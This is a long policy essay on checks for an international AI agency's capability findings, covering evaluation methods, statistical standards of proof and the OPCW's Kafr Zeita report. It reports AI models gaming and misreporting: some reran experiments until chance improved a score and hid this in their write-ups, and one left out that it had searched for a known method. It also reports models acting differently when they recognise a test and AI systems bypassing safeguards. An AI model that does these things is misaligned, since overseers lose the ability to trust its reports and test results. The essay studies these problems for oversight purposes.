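# Reasons, scientific review, reply and appeal as checks on an international AI agency's capability findings

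## What an AI agency's capability finding would be, and what global administrative law asks of it

A capability finding is a formal statement by the permanent staff of an international organisation that an AI model has, lacks or may have a specified ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. As of December 2026, no international organisation issues such findings. Developers test their own models, and some governments run institutes that test them too, but nobody is responsible for telling states that a particular model has become dangerous. In the autumn of 2026, a group of governments asked for a body that might take on this job.

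The agency's staff would hold a good deal of power. They would have to choose the tests, decide how hard to push a model and judge what the results mean outside the laboratory, because a test score alone does not settle whether it has reached a dangerous level of ability. A developer could lose a product launch because of their judgment, and its government could face a difficult meeting with other governments. Existing international bodies, and the lawyers who study them, suggest four checks on this judgment: published reasons, independent scientific review, a right of reply for the assessed states and developers, and appeal to the organisation's member states.

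### Secretariats and political organs

International agencies generally have two parts, a secretariat and political organs. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a director-general. Its inspectors, scientists, lawyers and administrators may not take instructions from their home governments. The political organs are bodies of member states, such as a board, council or conference, where diplomats speak for their governments and decide by vote or consensus. Broadly, the secretariat gathers facts and writes reports, and the political organs approve the budget, choose the director-general and decide what to do about the reports. The exact division of work varies greatly between organisations.

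The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. States declare what they hold. Inspectors measure it, take samples, review camera footage and compare the results with the declarations, and the secretariat reports its conclusions each year. If the inspectors think a state has broken its obligations, the director-general passes their report to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 states. The board, not the staff, decides whether the state is in non-compliance, and it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

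The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of member states' declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023. They still inspect chemical plants and investigate reports of chemical weapons use. Since 2018 the secretariat has also been tasked with identifying who was responsible for attacks in Syria, which brings its staff much closer to accusing a government than most international officials come. A council of 41 states and the conference of all members decide what follows from an accusation. In 2021, after the staff had attributed attacks to the Syrian air force, the conference suspended Syria's right to vote.

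The World Health Organization (WHO) has no inspectors with a right of entry. Its best-known pronouncement is the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern". Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general determines whether an outbreak qualifies, after consulting the state where it is happening and a committee of outside experts. Member states do not vote. The recommendations that come with the declaration are not binding, which may be why governments have let one official have so much discretion.

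### The finding and the decision

An AI agency would have to keep three acts separate. The first is setting a threshold, the level of ability at which treaty duties or a meeting of states would follow, which is for governments to do. For example, a treaty might oblige states to meet within two weeks once any model can shut down a national power grid unaided. The second is a capability finding, which states that a particular model can now do this. The third is the decision states reach at the meeting, which could be to hold back the model's release, demand better security around it, or do nothing.

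A finding is judged by whether it is true or, more often, by how well the evidence supports it, while a decision about how to respond is judged by whether it is wise. These questions call for different people and different arguments. A government could accept that the model can bring down the grid and still maintain that the developer's safeguards are good enough, or that defenders need the same model. It could also reject the finding but agree that the response would be right if the finding were true. An agency that doesn't separate the two questions encourages states to dispute the evidence when they object to the consequence.

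A capability finding is also not an accusation, unless the treaty forbids building such a model. When the IAEA's board finds a state in non-compliance, or the OPCW's staff attribute a gas attack, they are saying that someone did wrong, but a model can cross a threshold without anyone having done so. In this respect a capability finding is more like the WHO's declaration. An outbreak is nobody's offence, though governments have feared the declaration because of its effects on trade and travel. Developers would have similar reasons to fear a finding.

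How well the separation holds depends on what consequences the treaty attaches to the finding. If crossing a threshold leads only to a meeting, the states there can still do as they like, and the staff have decided very little. If it automatically halts deployment, the staff have in effect ordered the halt, even if they have no formal power to do so. The case for strong checks on the secretariat therefore grows as more consequences follow without a vote.

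### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, joined other leaders in launching *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems bypassing testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution, which could write standards, "enable verification" and convene governments once a model passes a capability threshold.

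The wording is cautious. The leaders asked states to "explore" an institution, which could enable verification without carrying it out. They also didn't say who would determine that a threshold had been crossed. Someone must do so before the power to convene states can be used. A secretariat that issues capability findings is the obvious candidate, though this is an inference and the text doesn't say it.

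Reports differ on how many governments signed. The Finnish presidency's list of 21 September has 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and two are Finland's president and prime minister. The list therefore covers 20 states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The presidency's Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. The Dutch government published a version a day later. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this version listed 21 countries and the Commission. The appeal was open to further endorsements, so the most likely explanation is that one more state joined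 overnight.

Which countries had not signed the appeal matters more than how many had. Stanciuc noted that, as of 22 September, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The first two are home to most of the developers whose models an agency would want to assess. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence. In Norway, Eriksen's *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (2026) reported that experts found the appeal toothless, among them the professor Morten Goodwin,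 who said it had no real power. That is a fair description of the document, because the signatories created no body and gave nobody any authority.

France did sign a later text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Six states signed it on 9 November (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with four civil society signatories and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI were not on that day's list, which remained open. The signatories cited the September appeal as part of the groundwork and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. A future secretariat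 could use these findings, but they would be the test results of many separate evaluators, and no secretariat would have endorsed them.

The Paris signatories placed oversight with "competent national authorities" and backed it with independent third-party evaluation. Unlike an agency that speaks for all its members, two national authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and neither would have a duty to defer to the other. Common methods would at least make it easier to see where they disagreed.

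Later that month, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave countries a year to draw up a framework for handling the risks of AI, with every part of the world included. He also warned that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported on 24 November. The framework could include an agency, or it could consist only of principles and an annual conference. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the follow-up falls to his successor. Researchers outside government have been more specific and have even drafted an agreement on superintelligence, but as of December 2026 an AI agency with a secretariat and political organs exists only in proposals.

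### Global administrative law

If a national regulator refuses a company a licence, the company can usually demand reasons, present its case and go to court, and parliament can summon the minister. Most of these checks are lost when an international body makes the same kind of judgment. National courts do not ordinarily have jurisdiction over the body, and no parliament can summon its director-general.

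The standard treatment of this problem is *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), by the law professors Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart. They observed that governments had shifted many regulatory decisions from the national to the global level, in fields from banking to refugees, and that international organisations and informal groups of officials now settled much of the detail. National governments and domestic legal systems do not directly control those bodies, and when a treaty created the body, its member states might not either. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart called the result an "accountability deficit". They saw two responses under way. Countries were trying to extend their own administrative law to international decisions that affected them, and international bodies were developing administrative law of their own.

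Global administrative law is their name for the mechanisms, principles, practices and shared understandings that make such bodies accountable. They singled out five standards:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can see what the body does and on what basis.
- **Participation:** those whom a decision affects have a chance to be heard.
- **Reasoned decision:** the body explains how it got from the evidence to the result.
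- **Legality:** the body stays within the powers and rules that it has.
- **Review:** someone can re-examine the body's rules and decisions, and do so effectively.

A capability finding fits comfortably within Kingsbury and colleagues' broad definition of administrative action, the sort of act these standards are for. The definition covers rulemaking, adjudication and other decisions that are neither treaty-making nor the simple settlement of a dispute between parties, including informal decisions that officials take in overseeing a regime. Their examples include the WHO's assessments of global health risks and its warnings, nuclear regulation by the IAEA, and the supervision of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Setting the technical detail of a threshold would also count, as rulemaking, if the treaty left it to a committee or to the staff.

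They also sorted global administration into five types: formal organisations founded by treaty, informal networks of national regulators, national regulators acting under a cooperative regime, hybrids of public and private bodies, and private institutions with regulatory functions. The proposed agency would be a formal organisation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the Paris signatories want to use to make test results comparable, looks like an informal network, a type that has no binding procedure for decisions. As of late 2026, AI evaluation happens almost entirely outside formal organisations. The checks matter most inside them, because a finding made in the name of all member states is much harder to dismiss than one institute's test report.

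A state could not sue anyone for breach of global administrative law, so its standards are more useful to people drafting a treaty than to a judge. Its founders called the field "embryonic", neither unified nor fully organized, and conceded that many international lawyers still thought of administration as something that states do. Later critics have raised objections that bear on whether states would accept an agency's findings at all. The founders' own research agenda included the hard question of how to secure accountability "without unduly compromising efficacy". For AI, much of the difficulty is time. An agency that spends nine months hearing everyone may produce an impeccable finding months after the developer has released the model.

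Staff of international organisations have long been able to take complaints against their employers to administrative tribunals, and occasionally the stakes are large. Kingsbury and colleagues cite José Bustani, whom the OPCW's member states dismissed as director-general after he had clashed with the United States over inspections of chemical facilities. In 2003 the tribunal of the International Labour Organization upheld parts of his complaint. Bustani could bring a case because he had been an employee. A company whose plant the OPCW inspects has no such tribunal, and an AI developer would have none either unless the drafters of an AI treaty provided one.

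### The four checks and who could use them

Each of the four checks puts one or more of the standards into practice. No AI agency has a charter that says who may start a check, so the last column below is inferred from how existing organisations work.

| Check | Standards it serves | Who could invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Transparency, reasoned decision | Nobody needs to: the secretariat would owe reasons with every finding, and any state, developer or scientist could object if they were missing or thin |
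| Independent scientific review | Review, of the science | The director-general, a political organ or the assessed state; a developer if the treaty allows it |
| Right of reply | Participation | The assessed state and the developer |
| Appeal to the political organs | Review, legality | Any member state; a developer only if a government takes up its case |

The assessed state is the one whose conduct, or whose developer's model, the finding concerns. Its interests will often match the developer's, but not always. A government might prefer to let a finding stand because it wants a reason to regulate the company, or because an appeal would mean showing rival states how the model works. The developer's only recourse would then be its reply.

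The table also favours those who want to contest a finding of danger. A secretariat can make the opposite error and report that a model lacks an ability it has. The developer and its government then have little reason to complain. The error puts other states and the public at risk, and a right of reply for the assessed side doesn't help them. They would have to rely on the published reasons to spot the error, and on a member state willing to request a scientific review or bring an appeal.

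## Where staff judgment enters a capability finding

Between receiving a model and issuing a finding about it, an agency's staff would make at least six choices, from picking a version of the model to inferring what it could do in the world. Two competent and honest teams can disagree on any of these choices, and national institutes and private evaluators have already had difficulty with all of them.

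### Which version of the model

During training, developers save many copies of a model, called checkpoints. A company may send one checkpoint to outside testers, give a later one to business partners and release a third. Staff must decide which of these checkpoints the finding covers. They must also decide whether to test the model with its safety training in place, since a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it.

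Results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much the choice of checkpoint matters. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small corporate network. The first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the difference. But the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

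The two versions confused outsiders too. Some observers thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the research group Epoch AI placed it about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the disagreement to the name, which covered both an early checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. A secretariat that had tested only the early checkpoint would have issued a finding that was accurate for that checkpoint but too low for the April one.

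### Which tasks

Staff cannot test "the ability to break into computer networks" directly, so they have to choose tasks that stand in for it, and good ones are scarce. AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks has only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Staff can tell from that result that the model's ability exceeds what the suite can measure, but not by how much, and a team with harder tasks might report a quite different finding.

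Evaluators also favour tasks that a computer can mark, because they are cheap to run. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises tests of whether AI can automate AI research for covering narrow, verifiable tasks, when much of real research is neither narrow nor verifiable. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A team that tested only coding would describe the same models as far closer to replacing a researcher. In the title of METR's update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

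A test task can also become less useful once models have trained on its solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had been trained on the paper, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and fell far short of SDPO's performance. Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, the two companies released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. One of these, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its account of the work, but it had searched the code it was given for the word "SDPO". Owen and Bye therefore attributed most of its score to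 memory.

A team that read only the scores would have recorded a large increase in inventiveness. Whether the leak matters depends on what the threshold covers. If it covers the ability to make discoveries, a remembered answer is not evidence of that ability. But if the concern is that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, one that remembers the recipe is as dangerous as one that works it out. Staff would have to decide which kind of threshold applies, because a treaty may not specify it.

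### How hard to push

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out what a model can do. The simplest form of this effort is computing power. Models process text in short chunks called tokens, and evaluators usually stop a run after a set number of them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when researchers raised this limit, models solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks only when allowed 10 million tokens or more. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million.

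The token budget can greatly change the headline figure. Evaluators often express ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a treaty set its threshold at a full working day, a team using the smaller budget would report that the model was well short of it and a team using the larger budget would report that it was well past it, though neither would have made a mistake. AISI chose the smaller budget deliberately for its trend line, to keep results comparable over the years.

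If a model's score is still rising when the computing budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report ability as a curve over computing power and state their other choices. This is good advice, but staff would still have to pick a point on the curve to compare with a threshold. That point would depend on whose budget they assume, a teenager's or an intelligence service's, and would change as tokens get cheaper.

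Prompts also affect scores. In a 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, the same reading-comprehension test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 82.7 for the American institute, 77.5 for the Singaporean and 73.3 for the British. The American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. Evaluators of newer models still have to decide how long to refine theirs.

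Giving an AI agent more help does not always raise its score. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 21 with web search and 26 without it, so it would have passed a 50% threshold only in the run without web search.

This effort is wasted if the model behaves differently when tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research that found frontier models, when asked, can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. Some also remark in their written reasoning that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting findings on how much this affects behavior. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing such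 remarks changed the rate of covert actions, but Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect in open-weight models. The absence of such remarks doesn't guarantee that a test is reliable, since the same review describes models that scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, although they never mentioned being tested.

That review also gives evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, which is somewhat reassuring for capability findings. Most of the research concerns whether models behave better when watched, and much less of it concerns whether they hide skills. Staff still need a policy for when a model recognises the test. They could issue the finding with a warning, discount the result, or refuse to issue a finding. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a precedent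 for refusal, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### What counts as a success

Marking can require judgment even when a test is designed to make it mechanical. Chandra and colleagues used physics problems with numerical answers that were hard to guess and easy to check. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the organisers went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems were all right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

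This will happen more often as models become more capable than the people who write the answer keys. A team that rechecks only the answers it marked wrong biases the score upward, because rechecking can then raise the score but never lower it. A team that rechecks nothing will understate the best models. Physics benchmarks seem to have had this problem more widely. When experts re-graded several of them for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they found broken evaluations and models close to the maximum score.

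Automated marking also produces errors. In the 2024 pilot, Singapore's institute first scored Llama at 89.9% on primary-school arithmetic problems, while the American team scored it at 96.4% and the British team at 94.8%. The teams compared code and, because they could see each other's logs, traced the gap to the way their programs read the answers and to limits on answer length. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2%.

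For longer tasks, staff must define success before they can count it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by nine national and EU bodies of whether AI agents commit fraud or leak private information. When an instruction was vague, an agent failed if it either did something potentially harmful or could not work its tools. That rule may suit a safety test, but in a capability finding it would not distinguish a dangerous model from one that cannot work its tools. The participants also tried using AI models as judges, but AISI reports that these often disagreed with human annotators and could not reliably replace them. This is a problem for an agency that must mark thousands of long transcripts by a deadline.

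Judges can be too generous as well as too strict. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a lenient reading, but its method slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared runs of similar length and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Sol and Fable 5 had both rerun nearly identical experiments until they got a better number by chance, and they hid this in their write-ups or mentioned it only in passing.

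### Who bears the doubt

Suppose a treaty sets a threshold at 50% of a set of 200 tasks, and a new model solves 92 of them, or 46%, in the secretariat's first run. The 200 tasks are a sample of those that staff might have set, so the score carries a margin of error. The standard error, usually calculated as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, is about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 39 to 53%. The staff then spend another month on better prompts and tools, and the model solves 108 tasks, or 54%, with an interval of about 47 to 61%.

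The 50% line lies inside both intervals, so neither the apparent fail in the first run nor the apparent pass in the second establishes which side of the line the model is on. The secretariat's report therefore depends on the rule it applies when a result is uncertain.

| Rule | First run: 92 of 200 | Second run: 108 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Report the ability only if the whole interval is above 50% | Not reported | Not reported |
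| Go by the score alone | Not reported | Reported |
| Report the ability unless the whole interval is below 50% | Reported | Reported |

The top rule gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, and the bottom rule gives it to the public. The month of extra work changes nothing under either rule. With 200 tasks, the top rule requires a score of at least 114 for a finding that the model has the capability, while the bottom rule clears a model only at 86 or below. For any score from 87 to 113, the outcome depends only on which rule is used.

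More tasks would narrow the uncertainty interval. If a model scored 54% on about 600 tasks, the whole interval would be above 50%. But if each task takes an expert a day or more, 600 such tasks may not exist.

The interval also leaves out most sources of error, such as grading mistakes, because it covers only the chance involved in which tasks were drawn. If eight of the answers marked wrong in the first run were in fact right, the score would be exactly 50%. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. In the physics test, GLM scored lower with web search largely because one early sign error spread through a group of linked problems, so a single mistake was counted as several failures.

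Staff have a decent argument for preferring the second run, because a better attempt to bring out what the model can do is better evidence of its capability. But staff who keep adjusting their prompts until a score crosses the threshold are doing what Sol and Fable 5 did with their reruns. Comparing the runs task by task would help. If the second run solved all of the original 92 tasks and 16 more, the new methods clearly worked, but if it solved 60 new ones and lost 44 old ones, chance could account for the difference. Staff could also commit in advance to a number of attempts. The three institutes in the 2024 pilot discussed registering their experiments beforehand for similar reasons.

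Real intervals can be much wider than the invented ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the model had nearly saturated the test and that METR had few very long tasks. In a reanalysis of METR's data, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated rate of progress barely changed in any version of the analysis, which is useful to forecasters. But a treaty threshold is a fixed level, and the estimated level is less certain than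 the rate.

The units can also mislead. The statistician Fithian (2026) recalculated the figures for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Governments that set a threshold in hours might assume a wider safety margin than they have.

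The secretariat's staff cannot use statistics to decide whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. If the treaty doesn't set a rule, the staff will choose one, perhaps without noticing. It would be better for governments to set a standard of proof, meaning how sure the secretariat must be, before anyone knows whose model it will count against.

### From the test to the world

Even if a model earned a perfect score with no margin of error, staff would still have to make the hardest inference, from simulated networks to defended ones. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside. AISI says explicitly that its results do not show how models would fare against defended systems in the real world. A threshold would probably concern defended systems, because those are the ones governments worry about. Two teams could agree on every number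 and still write opposite findings, because one might reason that a model which finishes a 20-hour attack unaided could handle some defenders too, while the other might decline to go beyond the simulation.

Models have often performed worse at work than their strong test results suggested. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability. In physics, Chandra and colleagues similarly distinguished solving a well-posed problem from knowing which problem is worth posing.

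A finding may also understate what a skilled person could do with a model. Most tests have the model work alone, whereas an attacker could check its output, correct it and try again. Chandra and colleagues expect this kind of back-and-forth to substantially improve even the weakest agents they tested.

Better access does not solve the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence that Anthropic shared about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR reported that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not judge for themselves. An international secretariat could easily be in the same position, with a firm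 conclusion to announce but little evidence it is allowed to publish.

### Matching the checks to the errors

Who can catch an error depends on who knows about it and who gains from pointing it out. A developer knows its model best but has little reason to correct a finding that is too mild, so the staff can count on it only to point out successes they were wrong to credit. Diplomats can't add much on answer keys or token budgets, but they are better placed to notice if the staff applied a different rule from the one their governments agreed on. The pairings below are inferences from the cases above, because no agency has tried them.

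| Step | An error staff could make | Check best placed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Testing an early checkpoint and missing a stronger one | Published reasons that identify the version, so that people with access to a stronger one can object |
| Tasks | Using tasks that are too narrow, or whose answers the model has already seen | Independent scientific review |
| Elicitation | Stopping while the score is still rising | Independent scientific review, including a repeat of the test by another laboratory |
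| Scoring | Crediting a success that wasn't one | Right of reply for the developer |
| Scoring | Marking a correct answer wrong | Independent scientific review |
| Uncertainty | Leaving out the interval, or not saying who bears the doubt | Published reasons |
| Uncertainty | Applying a different rule on doubt from the one in the treaty | Appeal to the political organs |
| Inference to the world | Treating success against an undefended network as success against a defended one | Independent scientific review by specialists in the field concerned |

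## Published reasons and the standard of proof

Published reasons can expose a wrong model version or a missing margin of error only if the secretariat has to state the version and the margin. A duty to give reasons requires the decision-maker to explain how the evidence and the rules led to the result, clearly enough for the people affected to dispute it. A score alone would not meet this duty, nor would an assurance that the staff had weighed everything carefully. For a capability finding, the staff would have to state the threshold, what they tested, how the results led to their conclusion and how sure they are of it.

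### The case for reasons

Richard Stewart, one of the founders of global administrative law, later argued in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014) that officials who expect scrutiny have to justify their decisions by the body's stated aims, which makes it harder for them simply to serve a powerful member. The duty to give reasons also helps the affected party respond. A developer told only that its model is dangerous can do little but deny it, but if it also learns which tasks the staff counted as successes, it can look for mistakes. Courts that review officials usually insist on reasons, because nobody can review a decision properly without knowing its basis.

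Reasons also make inconsistency visible. If the staff find that one company's model has crossed a threshold and a rival's similar model has not, they have to explain the difference. Stewart gives the example of a 2008 case in which the Court of Arbitration for Sport set aside a boxer's exclusion from the Olympics because the federation had no reasoned basis for departing from its earlier rules.

Stewart conceded that security bodies often avoid giving reasons because they want speed, secrecy and freedom to bargain, and that agreement among experts usually suffices for setting technical standards. An AI agency would resemble both kinds of body. But states should not bargain over a capability finding, and agreeing on a general standard does not involve judging a particular company's product. Speed and secrecy are stronger objections to requiring reasons, but they affect how long the reasons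 should be and who may read them more than whether the staff should write any.

Stewart thought that requiring reasons might do much good even without a court to enforce the requirement, if the body also published information and let outsiders comment before it decided. He expected many administrative lawyers to call this heresy. International bodies depend on others to act on their decisions, and those others can decline. For example, a national regulator that received a thinly reasoned finding could set it aside and trust its own institute's tests.

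International law doesn't yet impose a general duty to give reasons that an AI agency would inherit. Hepburn (2012), in *The Duty to Give Reasons for Administrative Decisions in International Law*, found few cases on the duty in trade, investment and human rights law. He found some agreement that the duty is desirable, but little on why. Most of the cases concern national authorities, such as a ministry that refused a licence, rather than the staff of an international organisation. Drafters who want the duty would have to write it into the treaty.

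### Two objections

Sceptics object that officials can decide first and write the reasons afterwards. A director-general might choose an answer for diplomatic reasons and have the lawyers and scientists justify it. Honest staff can do much the same without noticing, once they have a score and a hunch about what it means.

Committing to the criteria before testing makes this harder. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It asks evaluators to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Staff who had registered them in advance could still change their minds, but they would have to explain why in public.

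A recent case shows the value of keeping old criteria on record. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came with a rewritten threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company reported that its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good grounds for the change, and outsiders can at least ask for them because they can compare the two wordings.

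The other objection is that experts often know more than they can put into words. An experienced microbiologist may see at once that a model's advice would get a novice past a difficult step but struggle to explain how she knows, so requiring written reasons might make her judgment look weaker than it is. This is true to a degree, but readers don't need a full account of her thinking. They need to know what she examined, whether she knew which model had written the advice, and whether other specialists independently reached the same verdict. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask for a description of the graders and the level of agreement between them. Agreement isn't proof, since people with the same training can share a mistake, but it gives an outsider some reason to trust the verdict.

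Writing out a judgment can also improve it. The physicists who supplied problems for Chandra and colleagues' test found errors in their own solutions only when someone asked them to check.

### The Kafr Zeita report

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, a unit of the secretariat, writes some of the most thoroughly reasoned findings of any international body. Its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), published on 21 January 2026, covers a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita, Syria, on 1 October 2016. Under its 2018 mandate, the team investigates an attack only after a separate fact-finding mission has determined that chemical weapons were used or likely used. The team establishes facts and may not assign criminal guilt or make a final finding that Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

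The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had taken off from Hama airbase and dropped at least one chlorine cylinder, which injured 35 named people. In an investigation that ran from March 2024 to December 2025, it reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and consulted nine outside experts. The OPCW had held the cylinder since 2017.

The most useful part for an AI agency is the team's treatment of rival explanations. Syria's former government had denied using chemical weapons, so the team considered whether the government's opponents had staged the attack and how else the cylinder could have arrived.

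| Rival explanation | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Someone reused a cylinder from an earlier attack | Photographs from about 15 hours after the attack show a red-brown valve. Chlorine gives brass this colour, and corrosion later covers it. The team knew of no attack with such a cylinder since 2014 |
| Someone planted an empty commercial cylinder, and people faked symptoms | Traces in the paint, steel and brass formed a pattern that only chlorine gas would leave, and toxicologists found the symptoms consistent with an irritant gas |
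| A rocket or artillery piece launched the cylinder | It was larger than the improvised rockets known from the war and had no sign of a rocket motor |
| Someone threw it down from high ground | The damage implied an impact at 120 metres per second, and the valley's ridge is only 20 to 30 metres above its floor |
| An aeroplane dropped it | Twenty witnesses reported seeing or hearing a helicopter, and an aeroplane would have needed a flight path that didn't fit their accounts |

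Readers can check some of this themselves, including that a person on the ridge couldn't have caused the damage. Without air resistance, an object that falls from height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. From 30 metres that is about 24 metres per second, a fifth of the 120 that the damage required. To reach 120, the cylinder had to fall at least 730 metres or already be moving when its fall began. The team's expert ran over 40,000 simulations, and the results fit a slow helicopter above 800 metres or a fast one above 550.

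The team also stated that it could not authenticate its recordings of alleged radio traffic between the pilot and the airbase, or trace the order for the attack through the chain of command. It never visited the site, and it interviewed witnesses eight years after the events.

Some of the arguments are weaker than others. The team noted that the attack fitted a pattern of helicopter attacks it had already attributed to the government, an argument that will persuade only readers who accept those earlier attributions. Nobody supplied evidence that the attack was staged, but that is also weak support on its own, though the finding rests mainly on the physical evidence. A footnote counts 14 airbases within the helicopter's range but lists 13, the number in the main text. The error doesn't affect the finding, and readers can catch it only because the team printed the list.

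### Reasonable grounds

The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds". In the team's first report, on attacks at Ltamenah, the OPCW (2020) defined this as a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with the rest of the evidence, that would let "an ordinarily prudent person" reasonably believe that someone was involved. The team considers the standard similar to reasonable suspicion. It noted that the International Criminal Court requires reasonable grounds for an arrest warrant but proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction.

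This is a modest standard for such a serious charge. The team defends it on the grounds that others make the final decision, with its findings feeding into the political organs' deliberations and perhaps a later trial. That defence fails if a finding automatically triggers consequences.

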